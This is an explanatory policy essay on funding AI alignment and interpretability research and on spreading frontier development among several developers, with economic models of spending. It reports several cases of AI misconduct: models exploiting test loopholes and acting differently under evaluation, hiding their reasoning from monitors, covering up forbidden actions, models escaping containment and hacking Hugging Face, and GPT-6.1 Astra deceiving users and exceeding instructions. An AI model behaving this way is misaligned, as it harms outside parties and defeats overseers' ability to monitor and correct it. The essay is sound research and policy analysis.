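# Funding AI alignment and interpretability research, and keeping AI development in more than one developer's hands

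## The two policies and the problem they answer

Alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably pursue what people intend. Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI system's behaviour from what happens inside it. Both fields are branches of AI safety research, and the American and British governments now officially support them. People who want more money for this research often favour a second policy, which is to spread the development of the most capable AI systems among several developers so that no single company or government controls the technology.

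Alignment and interpretability research addresses the risk that an AI system will do something its developer did not intend. Keeping development in more than one developer's hands addresses what a single organisation could do with sole control of such systems, and the risk that it would make a mistake no rival could notice or correct. But the developers who would apply the research also compete with each other, so each policy affects how well the other works.

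### How a frontier model comes to behave as it does

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and frontier developers are the companies and projects that train them. In 2026 these models are general-purpose systems, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The same model can draft a contract, fix a program, and work as an agent that takes a long series of actions on a computer.

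A large language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training begins with random values. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a stretch of text, and the training program computes a loss. If the correct word had probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. An algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After training on trillions of words, the model predicts text very well and has learned grammar, arithmetic and programming. In the next stage, post-training, developers score the model's answers, by hand or automatically, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. According to Bengio and colleagues, gains in capability increasingly come from post-training.

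Developers choose the training text and the scoring method, and an algorithm finds the model's parameters. No engineer writes the model's behavior line by line. Many different sets of parameters would score well on the same training examples, so a good score doesn't establish what the model will do elsewhere. For example, if graders reward the answers they find convincing, a model that tells the truth will score well, but so will a model that agrees with the graders' mistakes. Researchers call the second habit sycophancy, and it is one of the most common faults in current models.

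With most machines, an engineer could settle the matter by looking inside. But Anthropic's interpretability team writes of large language models, on its research site *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Testing is the usual substitute, but it covers only the situations that testers think of. It has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

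Developers have also relied on the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, but that evidence is getting weaker too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The concern is practical, since Lindsey mentions AI systems that have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and others that tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

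Current models do roughly what people want most of the time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) called most of them "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about their successors. A model's good behaviour so far is some evidence about that model, but no developer can yet use it to demonstrate that the next, more capable model will behave well in situations nobody has tried.

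### Alignment, interpretability and capability research

A small piece of alignment research might start with one fault, such as deception. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten such faults, one at a time. MASK, a public test for deception, compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says without that pressure. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the safety scores to improve the method.

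Success was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed. If *s* is the safety score before training and *s′* the score after, on a scale where 1 is perfect, that share is (*s′* − *s*)/(1 − *s*). A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 would close three quarters of the gap. The best methods reduced the faults significantly, and the improvement carried over to a test that the agents had not trained against and to models up to 4.7 times larger than the target. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that a public test can measure. Alignment also includes supervising systems whose work people cannot reliably judge, where researchers have no score to show whether a fix has worked.

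Interpretability research starts instead from the inside of the network. A neural network contains many small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number that depends on the input. A researcher can collect the passages that one neuron responds to most strongly and look for what they have in common, such as French text or the mention of a deadline. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, audited the neurons of Qwen3-32B, a model whose parameters are public. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, reported that about 90% of these neurons seemed to have one main job and only 2 to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Many researchers had assumed that networks routinely pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. If Cammarata is right, understanding a whole network may be far easier than they thought, though Africa treats this as a working hypothesis.

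The deception work changes what a model does, though it may not explain why the model did it. The neuron audit explains a little of how a model works internally and leaves the model unchanged. Safety research includes both kinds of work, as well as testing for dangerous behaviour. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more.

Chen and colleagues distinguished safety from capability by measuring both, and they wanted methods that raised the safety scores while largely preserving the model's general ability. The distinction is harder to draw outside an experiment. A model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and a better product, and developers pursue both aims in post-training. The agents that did the alignment research in Chen and colleagues' experiment were also products of capability research. Labeling a project "safety" or "capability" therefore describes its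 purpose, but the project may affect both.

### The industry at the end of 2026

Five developers, all part of American companies, stand out for the compute they use (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run models). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 this was equivalent to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI were close in measured ability in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, noted that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one composite index and was three points behind on another.

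Other developers publish their models' parameters, so that anyone can run, study and change them. These open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up the date when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Estimates depend on the method. In May Epoch AI put the average lag at four months when it counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better, and at six months when it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months. The true lag is probably longer,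 since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not release everything they have.

Few organisations can afford to be at the front of AI development. The most expensive training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as in 2023, according to a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* based on Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs behind its released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Companies that learn from others what works can skip much of this exploration, which helps explain how followers stay within months of the leaders. Keeping the lead, however, requires heavy spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending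 on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The policies and the official texts

The first policy is to spend more on alignment and interpretability research than developers would if left to themselves. The money could come from governments, foundations or the developers.

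The United States adopted a version of the funding policy in July 2025, in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Control here means keeping an AI system within limits even if its aims are wrong, and robustness means resistance to inputs designed to make it fail. The full passage, available in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in a public archive of AI policy documents, starts from the premise that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Specialists know in general how language models work but often cannot say why a model produced a particular output. This makes AI systems' behaviour hard to predict, so they are hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake.

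The plan then makes three recommendations. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, should lead a technology programme on all three subjects, with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation. The next national strategy for AI research should prioritise these subjects. Federal agencies should organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws. The passage gives no funding figure. It also presents the work as useful, because better understanding would let the United States use AI more fully in national security.

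A week later the British government announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million ($20 million) international fund under its AI Security Institute, with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic among the backers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quotes two official reasons for the fund: the public needs protection from serious risks, and solving alignment "removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". For scale, Anthropic spent $20 million on compute and infrastructure every four to five hours in the third quarter of 2026.

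The second policy, called plural development here, is to keep several independent frontier developers in existence, with none able to dominate the rest. The alternative is a single project, in which frontier work merges into one company, government programme or international body.

### Three meanings of "diversifying"

A proposal to "diversify" AI development can call for more developers, more countries or more technical approaches. A plan can support one of these without supporting the others. The American plan, for example, takes a different position on each.

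The White House favoured having more AI developers. It promised "a supportive environment for open models" and proposed easier access to large-scale computing for startups and academics. The number of developers can be misleading, since the policy depends on their independence. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers, and Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its rivals. An open-weight release also spreads access to a model much more widely than it spreads the ability to train the next one.

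The White House wanted American dominance in AI rather than diversity among countries. Its plan opens with a race for "global dominance" and includes stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips. An industry with five strong American developers and no foreign ones would spread development across companies but concentrate it in one country, which matters a lot to a government worried about depending on another state.

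Variety in technical approaches is a separate matter. The plan called for research into "new and transformative paradigms", with the stated aim of American leadership in AI capabilities. Ten companies that train similar models on similar data would add little technical variety, while a single project could in principle run several different designs at once.

Safety research can lack variety too. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems with measurable results. A year later Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Both companies may be right, but the similarity is a caution for anyone who counts on rivalry between developers to keep different lines of research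 alive.

The distinction matters because the arguments for plural development do not all depend on the same kind of diversity. Worries about concentrated power are about who controls the systems, so the relevant diversity is among developers and countries. Avoiding a flaw that every system shares depends mainly on building the systems in different ways.

### Where the policies meet

Competition could make safety research more valuable. Several developers can use a published method, and each has a commercial reason to do so if customers prefer reliable systems, as the British argument about adoption implies. Rivals can also try different methods and expose weaknesses in each other's.

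The same competition can also discourage caution, because a developer that delays a release to apply a new safety method may fall behind one that does not. Formal models of racing try to describe this pressure precisely. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, in the safety framework it revised in April 2025, stated that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI has also promised to build voluntary standards with other frontier developers and to press for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. The framework allows a rival's conduct to lower OpenAI's requirements, and these promises are an attempt to prevent that. It remains an open question whether competition makes safety research more useful or undoes it.

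## Why developers may fund too little safety research

The argument for outside funding is that a developer considering only its own profit will spend less on safety research than is worthwhile for society. Economists call this a market failure, and here it has two causes. Rivals can use a published safety result without paying for it (a spillover), and much of the harm the result prevents would have fallen on people who neither built nor bought the AI system (an externality).

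In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Better containment would have spared the victims, but they had no say in how much OpenAI spent on it. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less reason to prevent harm when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example is an AI system that lets people make intimate images of others without consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the developer does not bear.

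### A numerical example

Suppose five developers of equal size sell similar AI systems, and one of them could find a better way to stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers. The research would cost $10 million. The method would prevent $12 million of expected harm (the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability) from each developer's systems. That developer would have borne $4 million of the harm, in lost customers and compensation, and outsiders would have borne the other $8 million. Once the first developer publishes the method, the other four can copy it for free.

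| Whose gains count | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer that does the research | $4 million | $10 million | −$6 million |
| All five developers | $20 million | $10 million | +$10 million |
| Everyone, including outsiders | $60 million | $10 million | +$50 million |

The developer would lose $6 million on the research, so it doesn't fund it, even though each dollar spent would prevent six dollars of harm. It doesn't count the $56 million that others would gain, $16 million for its rivals and $40 million for outsiders.

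More generally, let *C* be the cost of the research, *N* the number of developers that could use it, *b* the harm it prevents at each developer, and *s* the share of that harm the developer would have borne. A developer acting alone pays for the research only if *sb* is greater than *C*, although society gains whenever *Nb* is. In the example, any method that prevents between $2 million and $30 million of harm per developer is worth having, but no developer would pay for it alone.

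Keeping the method secret would not close the gap. Secrecy stops rivals from copying it, but the developer still gains only $4 million unless customers switch to the safer product, and the other four systems stay as dangerous as before. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* argues that frontier developers should share their safety research. Sharing makes each result more useful to the world, but it doesn't repay the company that produced it.

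Courts could narrow the gap by making developers pay for harm to outsiders, which raises *s*. If the developer in the example had to pay for all the harm its systems caused, it would gain $12 million from the research and would fund it. But a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $1 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and the problem is greatest for the largest disasters.

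### Research that pays for itself and research that doesn't

The argument is much weaker for research that improves the product. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes product accidents, which hurt the customer, from accidents that hurt third parties. When a chatbot invents a company policy, for example, the business that deployed it suffers and may look for another supplier. A developer that solved this problem would gain a large advantage, so Trout expects developers to spend heavily on it without encouragement. Developers have also made many small improvements to reinforcement learning from human feedback, post-training that relies on people's scores, because it makes their products more useful.

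Customers seldom see any benefit from precautions against a rare catastrophe that has never happened, and the developer pays for them now, while rivals may be spending the same money on getting ahead. Some safety research is also exploratory. For example, researchers who want to build AI systems with mathematically proven safety guarantees may need scientific breakthroughs before they have anything to sell. Almost all the cost of such research comes at the start and doesn't depend on how many products use the result, so a developer with a small market share has few sales from which to recover it. Research results are also easier to copy than factories or machines. Trout concludes that developers probably do too little of this exploratory work, for the same reasons that governments give grants for basic science.

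Direct evidence of the shortfall is limited. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said that safety research should have more or much more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included biased AI decisions, which are frequent but less catastrophic, about as many experts wanted more priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The result fits the theory, but a survey of opinion can't show what another dollar of research would achieve. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's shift towards more practical interpretability work also fits the theory, but both teams gave scientific reasons for the change, and a public laboratory might have made the same choice.

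Even ordinary product faults may get less research than they deserve. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a developer that sells access to one AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The developer first chooses how much safety training to pay for and then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can add safety training of its own before deciding how much to sell. An agency's cost per unit of output is

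*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^β,

where *n* is the effective amount of safety data behind its chatbot, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* (a different quantity from the *b* above) sets the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that penalty. Each extra batch of data therefore helps less than the one before.

The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, but the developer may spend too little. Its training improves every agency's chatbot, but it benefits only through higher fees, and bargaining leaves part of the gain with the agencies. If better training raised the agencies' profits by $30 million and the developer could capture half of that in fees, it would spend at most $15 million. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more data can reduce and leaves out catastrophic risks. It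 still gives a reason to doubt that the market will fix every problem customers notice, because a frontier developer's customers keep much of the benefit of its work.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers sometimes give up revenue over a safety problem. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, 28 September. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back for directions.

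These alignment failures were also product defects. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. A customer who leaves an agent alone with company files needs to know that it will stay within its instructions and report truthfully what it did. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back, and now has one to fund alignment research, since a method that fixed the faults in time would have saved a model it had already paid to train.

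The case is good evidence that alignment can pay for itself when customers would notice the failure. It is much weaker evidence about exploratory research. OpenAI rejected a finished model using tests it already had, and doing so didn't require it to fund work that mainly helps rivals or the public.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is harder to explain by customer demand. The company paused some training for two weeks, and in August its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold. Fortune quotes its statement that it "incurred great cost" in improving security. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new monitoring system raises the compute cost of the work it covers by about 20%, and that OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this. OpenAI's second stated reason, given in *Pacing model development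 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

A company that fears lawsuits, regulation or a ruined reputation already has some reason to avoid harming others. One company's accident can also damage the reputation of its whole industry. Trout writes that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators realised that a failure at any one of them would hurt them all, and over time they built an unusually effective system for policing each other. AI developers may come to the same conclusion. But the nuclear operators acted after a disaster, and OpenAI tightened its containment after its models had attacked five outside services. Research has to start earlier to prevent the first accident.

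### Compulsory insurance as a way to pay

Grants are the usual remedy for spillovers. Another, which Trout proposes, is to make frontier developers buy insurance against catastrophes. In the numerical example, a single insurer covering all five developers would benefit from the savings at every one of them. It would gain at least $20 million from the $10 million project, and up to $60 million if the law made developers pay for all the harm they did to outsiders.

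American car insurers set a precedent by jointly funding a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. A few large insurers could coordinate more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers, and the insurers could benefit from safer cars whichever manufacturer sold them. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what it finds.

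A law that only required every AI company to buy insurance would achieve much less. Trout expects the largest developers to insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Other insurers would offer small policies, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait for loss data instead of studying the risks in advance.

Trout's preferred law would cover only the few developers at the frontier and only named catastrophic risks, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or help with biological weapons. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure) would not count. Conversations with insurers suggested that a few might sell policies covering a few hundred million dollars, for 6 to 10% of the insured amount, but that the market would probably fail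 for cover much above $500 million. The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't form one, it could force insurers to provide the cover through a joint underwriting association. Trout prefers the mutual because it would charge less, could borrow engineers from its members and would have more reason to invest in preventing losses.

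Either arrangement would in effect make companies help pay for a joint safety research programme. The cost would be modest for the industry. With a premium of 10% of the insured amount, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million, or about two days of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure. Only part of the premium would go to research, because the insurer also has to hold money for claims.

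The weak points are serious:

- An insurer saves money by reducing payouts, and it can do that by fighting claims or hiding evidence as well as by preventing harm. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, which compares a developer with normal industry practice, a monopoly insurer might even prefer that practice to stay undemanding.
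- AI catastrophes have almost no history from which to calculate a premium. Insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the September 2001 attacks and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic caught them unprepared.
- Insurers would have little reason to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products. Trout expects them to support tests for dangerous abilities, methods for controlling untrustworthy agents and possibly interpretability.

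Because of that last limit, insurance can't replace grants, as Trout accepts. Insurance suits research that makes today's systems safer, but exploratory work with the weakest commercial case would still need public or charitable money. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the analysis but would plausibly benefit from a larger market.

### Does public money displace private money?

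A grant adds less than its full amount to safety research if the recipient would have done the work anyway. If a government pays $10 million for a project on which a developer had planned to spend $6 million, and the developer moves its money to capability research, spending on safety research rises by only $4 million. Developers might also delay safety work in the hope that a government will pay for it.

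Economists have studied whether public research money adds to private research spending or replaces it in other fields, with mixed results. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 35 years of evidence in 2000 and could not reach a general verdict. Scott Wallsten, also in 2000, found that grants from an American programme for small businesses displaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. By contrast, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in defence spending to separate cause from effect, and found that in the rich countries they studied, a 10% rise in government research funding led companies to raise their own research spending by roughly 5%.

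Research funding can also displace other research by raising wages. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much of the increase in American government research spending went into higher pay for scientists and engineers, because their number grows slowly. Companies that received no public money then had to pay more for the same staff. The effect could be strong in alignment research if experienced people are scarce, and grants that train new researchers would avoid some of it.

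None of these studies is about AI, but together with the market-failure argument they suggest that public funding should displace the most private spending where developers already have a good reason to pay, as with methods that make a chatbot follow instructions. Displacement should be smallest for exploratory work that no developer would fund alone, because there is little private money to displace. A public funder can't easily tell how much a developer would have spent, since developers keep much of the relevant information private. Even when companies contribute to a public project, as Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business did with the British government's Alignment Project, they might have spent the same money on safety without it.

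### Research funding as a substitute for regulation

Another objection is that a government can present a fund for alignment research as its response to AI risk and leave developers free to carry on as before. The American plan's recommendations on interpretability, for instance, give federal agencies work but put no duty on developers. This approach is politically easier because a fund is cheap and the industry welcomes it, while binding rules provoke opposition.

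Trout considers a related danger, that effective supervision by insurers would crowd out public rules and keep governments from developing their own expertise. Trout answers that private and public rules sometimes support each other. Car insurers, for example, lobbied the American government to make airbags compulsory.

The main reply to the objection is that some rules depend on methods that don't exist yet. In mature safety-critical industries, a regulator can often require a product to meet a measured standard of reliability. But Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. This makes it harder to write testing standards and to decide who is liable when something goes wrong.

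OpenAI's own proposal for common rules has this problem. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for shared safety standards under which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass. A legislature that adopted it now would have to decide both without an agreed method of measurement.

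Governments can require developers to report accidents and disclose their safety procedures without waiting for a breakthrough in interpretability, and Bengio and colleagues note that several jurisdictions have created such frameworks. A rule can also increase private spending on the missing research. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises investment by developers and their customers, though a very strict one cuts profits and might drive the developer out of the market. Bengio and colleagues call the choice about timing an "evidence dilemma," because rules made too early may be ineffective or harmful, while rules that wait for conclusive evidence may come after the damage. Research funding makes the dilemma easier only if governments use the results. For example, they could pay for a way to test whether a model can evade monitoring and then require developers to pass the test.

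## How much to spend, and what to give up for it

The market-failure argument implies that developers spend too little on safety research, but it doesn't show how much a government should add. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to calculate an amount from the value American agencies already put on saving a life. Existential risk here means the chance that AI kills everyone, because people misuse it or because a system escapes human control.

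### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so this is more than a year's output. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, which Jones puts at about 5% of GDP, though it is nearly 6%.

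The calculation gives no weight to future generations and uses a fairly low risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount.

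The $100,000 is the most a person should pay to remove the risk completely. No known programme would do that, so the right budget depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

### The full model

In Jones's model a typical person has income *y*, spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*,

where *u*(*c*) is the benefit from consumption now, δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction after spending *x*, *V* is the value of life after the dangerous period, and β discounts the future slightly. At the best *x*, the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in safety. If *s* is the share of income spent, this condition becomes

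*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so *v* is about 180 for a life valued at $10 million. Jones thinks η is plausibly at least 0.01. With a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

An exact answer needs a formula for how the risk responds to spending. If people spend *z* years' worth of GDP in total, Jones's formula amounts to

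δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^*z*,

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable part that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline δ₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are one half. Unlimited spending would therefore leave a risk of 0.5%. A whole year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second year's would cut it to 0.625%.

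The baseline danger arrives after ten years, and the model's answer is to spend 15.8% of GDP in each of them. That would leave a risk of 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
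| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Spending falls when money is much less effective than in the baseline, because spending it isn't worth much, and also when money is much more effective, because the work is finished sooner.

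Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0 and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%, because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 13%.

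### The effect of an extra dollar

These shares look far too high given their inputs. Removing a 1% risk entirely is worth $100,000 a person, or $10,000 a year for ten years, which is about 12% of GDP. Yet the baseline answer is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years and remove only a third of the risk. Each person would give up about $134,000 for extra safety worth about $33,000.

The likely cause is that the risk formula counts the effect of ten years of spending, but the model weighs the value of life, measured in years of consumption, against only one year of that spending. Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's own results show what the corrected model would give. A 1% risk gets the answer Jones reports for 0.1%, which is to spend nothing. A 5% risk gets the answer for 0.5%, which is to spend 8.3% of GDP a year. The simpler estimate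 falls from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $54 billion.

A large risk can therefore still justify very large spending, but Jones's conclusion that most reasonable inputs justify at least 1% of GDP a year doesn't hold up. Much more depends on how effective the spending is, and that input has the least evidence behind it. Jones assumed a range for ξ and did not estimate it from data.

Another way to judge a budget is by how much it would have to reduce the risk to pay for itself. One billion dollars is less than $3 for each American. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending pays for itself if it reduces a 1% risk by about one part in 35,000. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, straightforward to justify. That amount would have to reduce the same risk by about one part in 350. Counting lives outside the United States would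 lower the reduction needed in both cases.

With Jones's baseline inputs, the first billion would remove about 1/87,000 of the risk and wouldn't pay for itself. But under the same formula, the first billion is only about 2% more effective than the thousandth billion. In a small field, the first grants can go to the most promising projects, so early money could easily do several times more good than the formula implies. It could also do nothing, or speed up capability research and increase the risk.

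Nobody has measured how much spending on this research lowers the risk of extinction. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment reduced faults such as deception with very little compute, but there is no accepted way to estimate how much an improvement on a deception test lowers that risk. If the researchers' survey is even roughly right about the risk, there is a strong case for spending the first few billion dollars, but spending hundreds of billions would require much better evidence about what the money would buy.

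Jones's figure is broader than a research budget. The pandemic's 4% was mostly economic activity that people gave up, and Jones lists slower development and a focus on narrow AI, such as medical research, among the possible ways to reduce the risk. Research alone could hardly absorb such sums quickly. At $1 million a year per researcher, including compute, $100 billion would pay for 100,000 researchers for a year.

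### What funders and developers spend now

Charitable spending is much smaller than any of these amounts. The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of the main charitable funders, lists grants that add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. One foundation, Coefficient Giving, accounts for about $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The expected 2026 total is about 0.006% of American GDP and equals about 17 days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

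Both totals are rough. Many entries are best guesses from public information. Longview Philanthropy's expected $350 million, for example, is double its total for the first half of the year. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. The totals also cover more than alignment and interpretability. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million includes work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. But Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 leaves out any grants it didn't publish.

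The bulletin's staff figures add up to about 110 full-time posts, but these posts are for people who give out the money, not for researchers. A count of researchers would depend heavily on whether it included developers' post-training staff, whose work is only partly about safety.

The largest omission is spending by developers and governments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives one of the few available figures, Anthropic's estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July. If that week was typical of the third quarter, and research took 60% of Anthropic's compute, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, safety research would have used about $360 million of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter. That is about two thirds of what all the listed charities gave in 2025, and it excludes salaries.

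The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it suggests that developers now pay for a large part of the world's safety research. Even if the worldwide total were $10 billion a year, it would be a tenth of the amount Jones thinks is easy to justify.

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

Chips are scarce, so a developer can't always buy more compute for safety research and must sometimes take it from other work. According to the registration statement that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asked where the compute for safety research should come from.

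In Gan's model, a single developer starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. A regulator can move compute from either of the other uses into safety research. The regulator wants to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible without hurting customers too much or delaying any new capability by more than twelve months.

The story covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do all of a developer's programming and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability at full speed is 75%, a figure that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, used only as an illustration in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). Gan repeats the calculation with 25%.

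At any moment the danger per month is

(*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*).

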